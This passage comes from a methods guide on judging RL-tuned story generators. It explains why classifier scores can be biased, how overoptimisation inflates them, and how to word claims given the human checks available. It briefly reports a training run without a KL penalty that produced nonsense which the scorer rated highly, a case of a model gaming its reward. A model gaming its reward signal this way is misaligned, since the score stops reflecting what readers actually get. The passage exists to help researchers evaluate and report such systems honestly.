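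Low variability also does not reduce bias. Scoring ten times as many stories only narrows the interval around the same wrong value. In Landesberg and Narayan's experiments, 95% intervals based on raw judge scores did not contain the true value in any of 50 repetitions.

Relying on large gaps also assumes that the scorer's errors affect both systems about equally. That is reasonable when neither system has been trained against the scorer. After such training, either a real improvement or overoptimisation could produce a large gap. Ziegler and colleagues' run without a KL penalty, for example, produced nonsense that scored highly.

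The defence holds for everyday development. A team can use the score to catch a broken run, compare settings or training algorithms, or decide which generators to test with human ratings. But the team needs human ratings to support a claim about readers.

### How to word the claim

The wording should depend on what people have checked. These examples use the figures from the prediction-powered example, plus an invented correlation.

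| Human check | A claim the evidence supports | A claim that goes too far |
|---|---|---|
| None | "Training raised the classifier's average score from 0.50 to 0.90 on new openings." | "The stories are happier." |
| Base-model stories only | "On base-model stories, the score had a correlation of 0.6 with human ratings. We did not test it on the tuned model's stories." | "Because the score is validated, its rise shows that readers find the stories happier." |
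| Blinded ratings of both models' stories | "Readers rated the tuned model's stories 0.9 marks higher on a 7-point scale (95% interval 0.7 to 1.1)." | "The tuned model is better aligned." |

Without a human check, even the claim that text is "more positive according to the classifier" is slightly risky, because readers tend to forget the qualification. A paper should name the classifier and its training data, so that readers know whether the scores come from a model trained on product reviews or on stories.

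If a team has compared the score with human ratings only on the base model's text, it can call the score a plausible guide to positivity and has good reason to run the experiment, but it cannot convert the rise in score into an expected gain for readers. If it has also run a best-of-n pilot, it can report the n up to which human ratings kept rising, and note that training may have optimised the score further than the pilot did.

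With blinded ratings of both models, the paper can leave the classifier out of its main claim. It should still report the raw change in classifier score alongside the change in human ratings, since the gap between 2.4 marks and 0.9 is useful to anyone planning to use the same scorer. If the interval for the human change includes zero, the paper should report no clear improvement for readers, however much the classifier score rose.

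Researchers who call a model "aligned" have to say what it is aligned with, and test that. A team that wanted a generator to follow requests about mood could claim that the tuned model fulfils requests for happy stories more often than the base model does, and requests for sad stories just as often. The team would first need raters to judge stories against both kinds of request.
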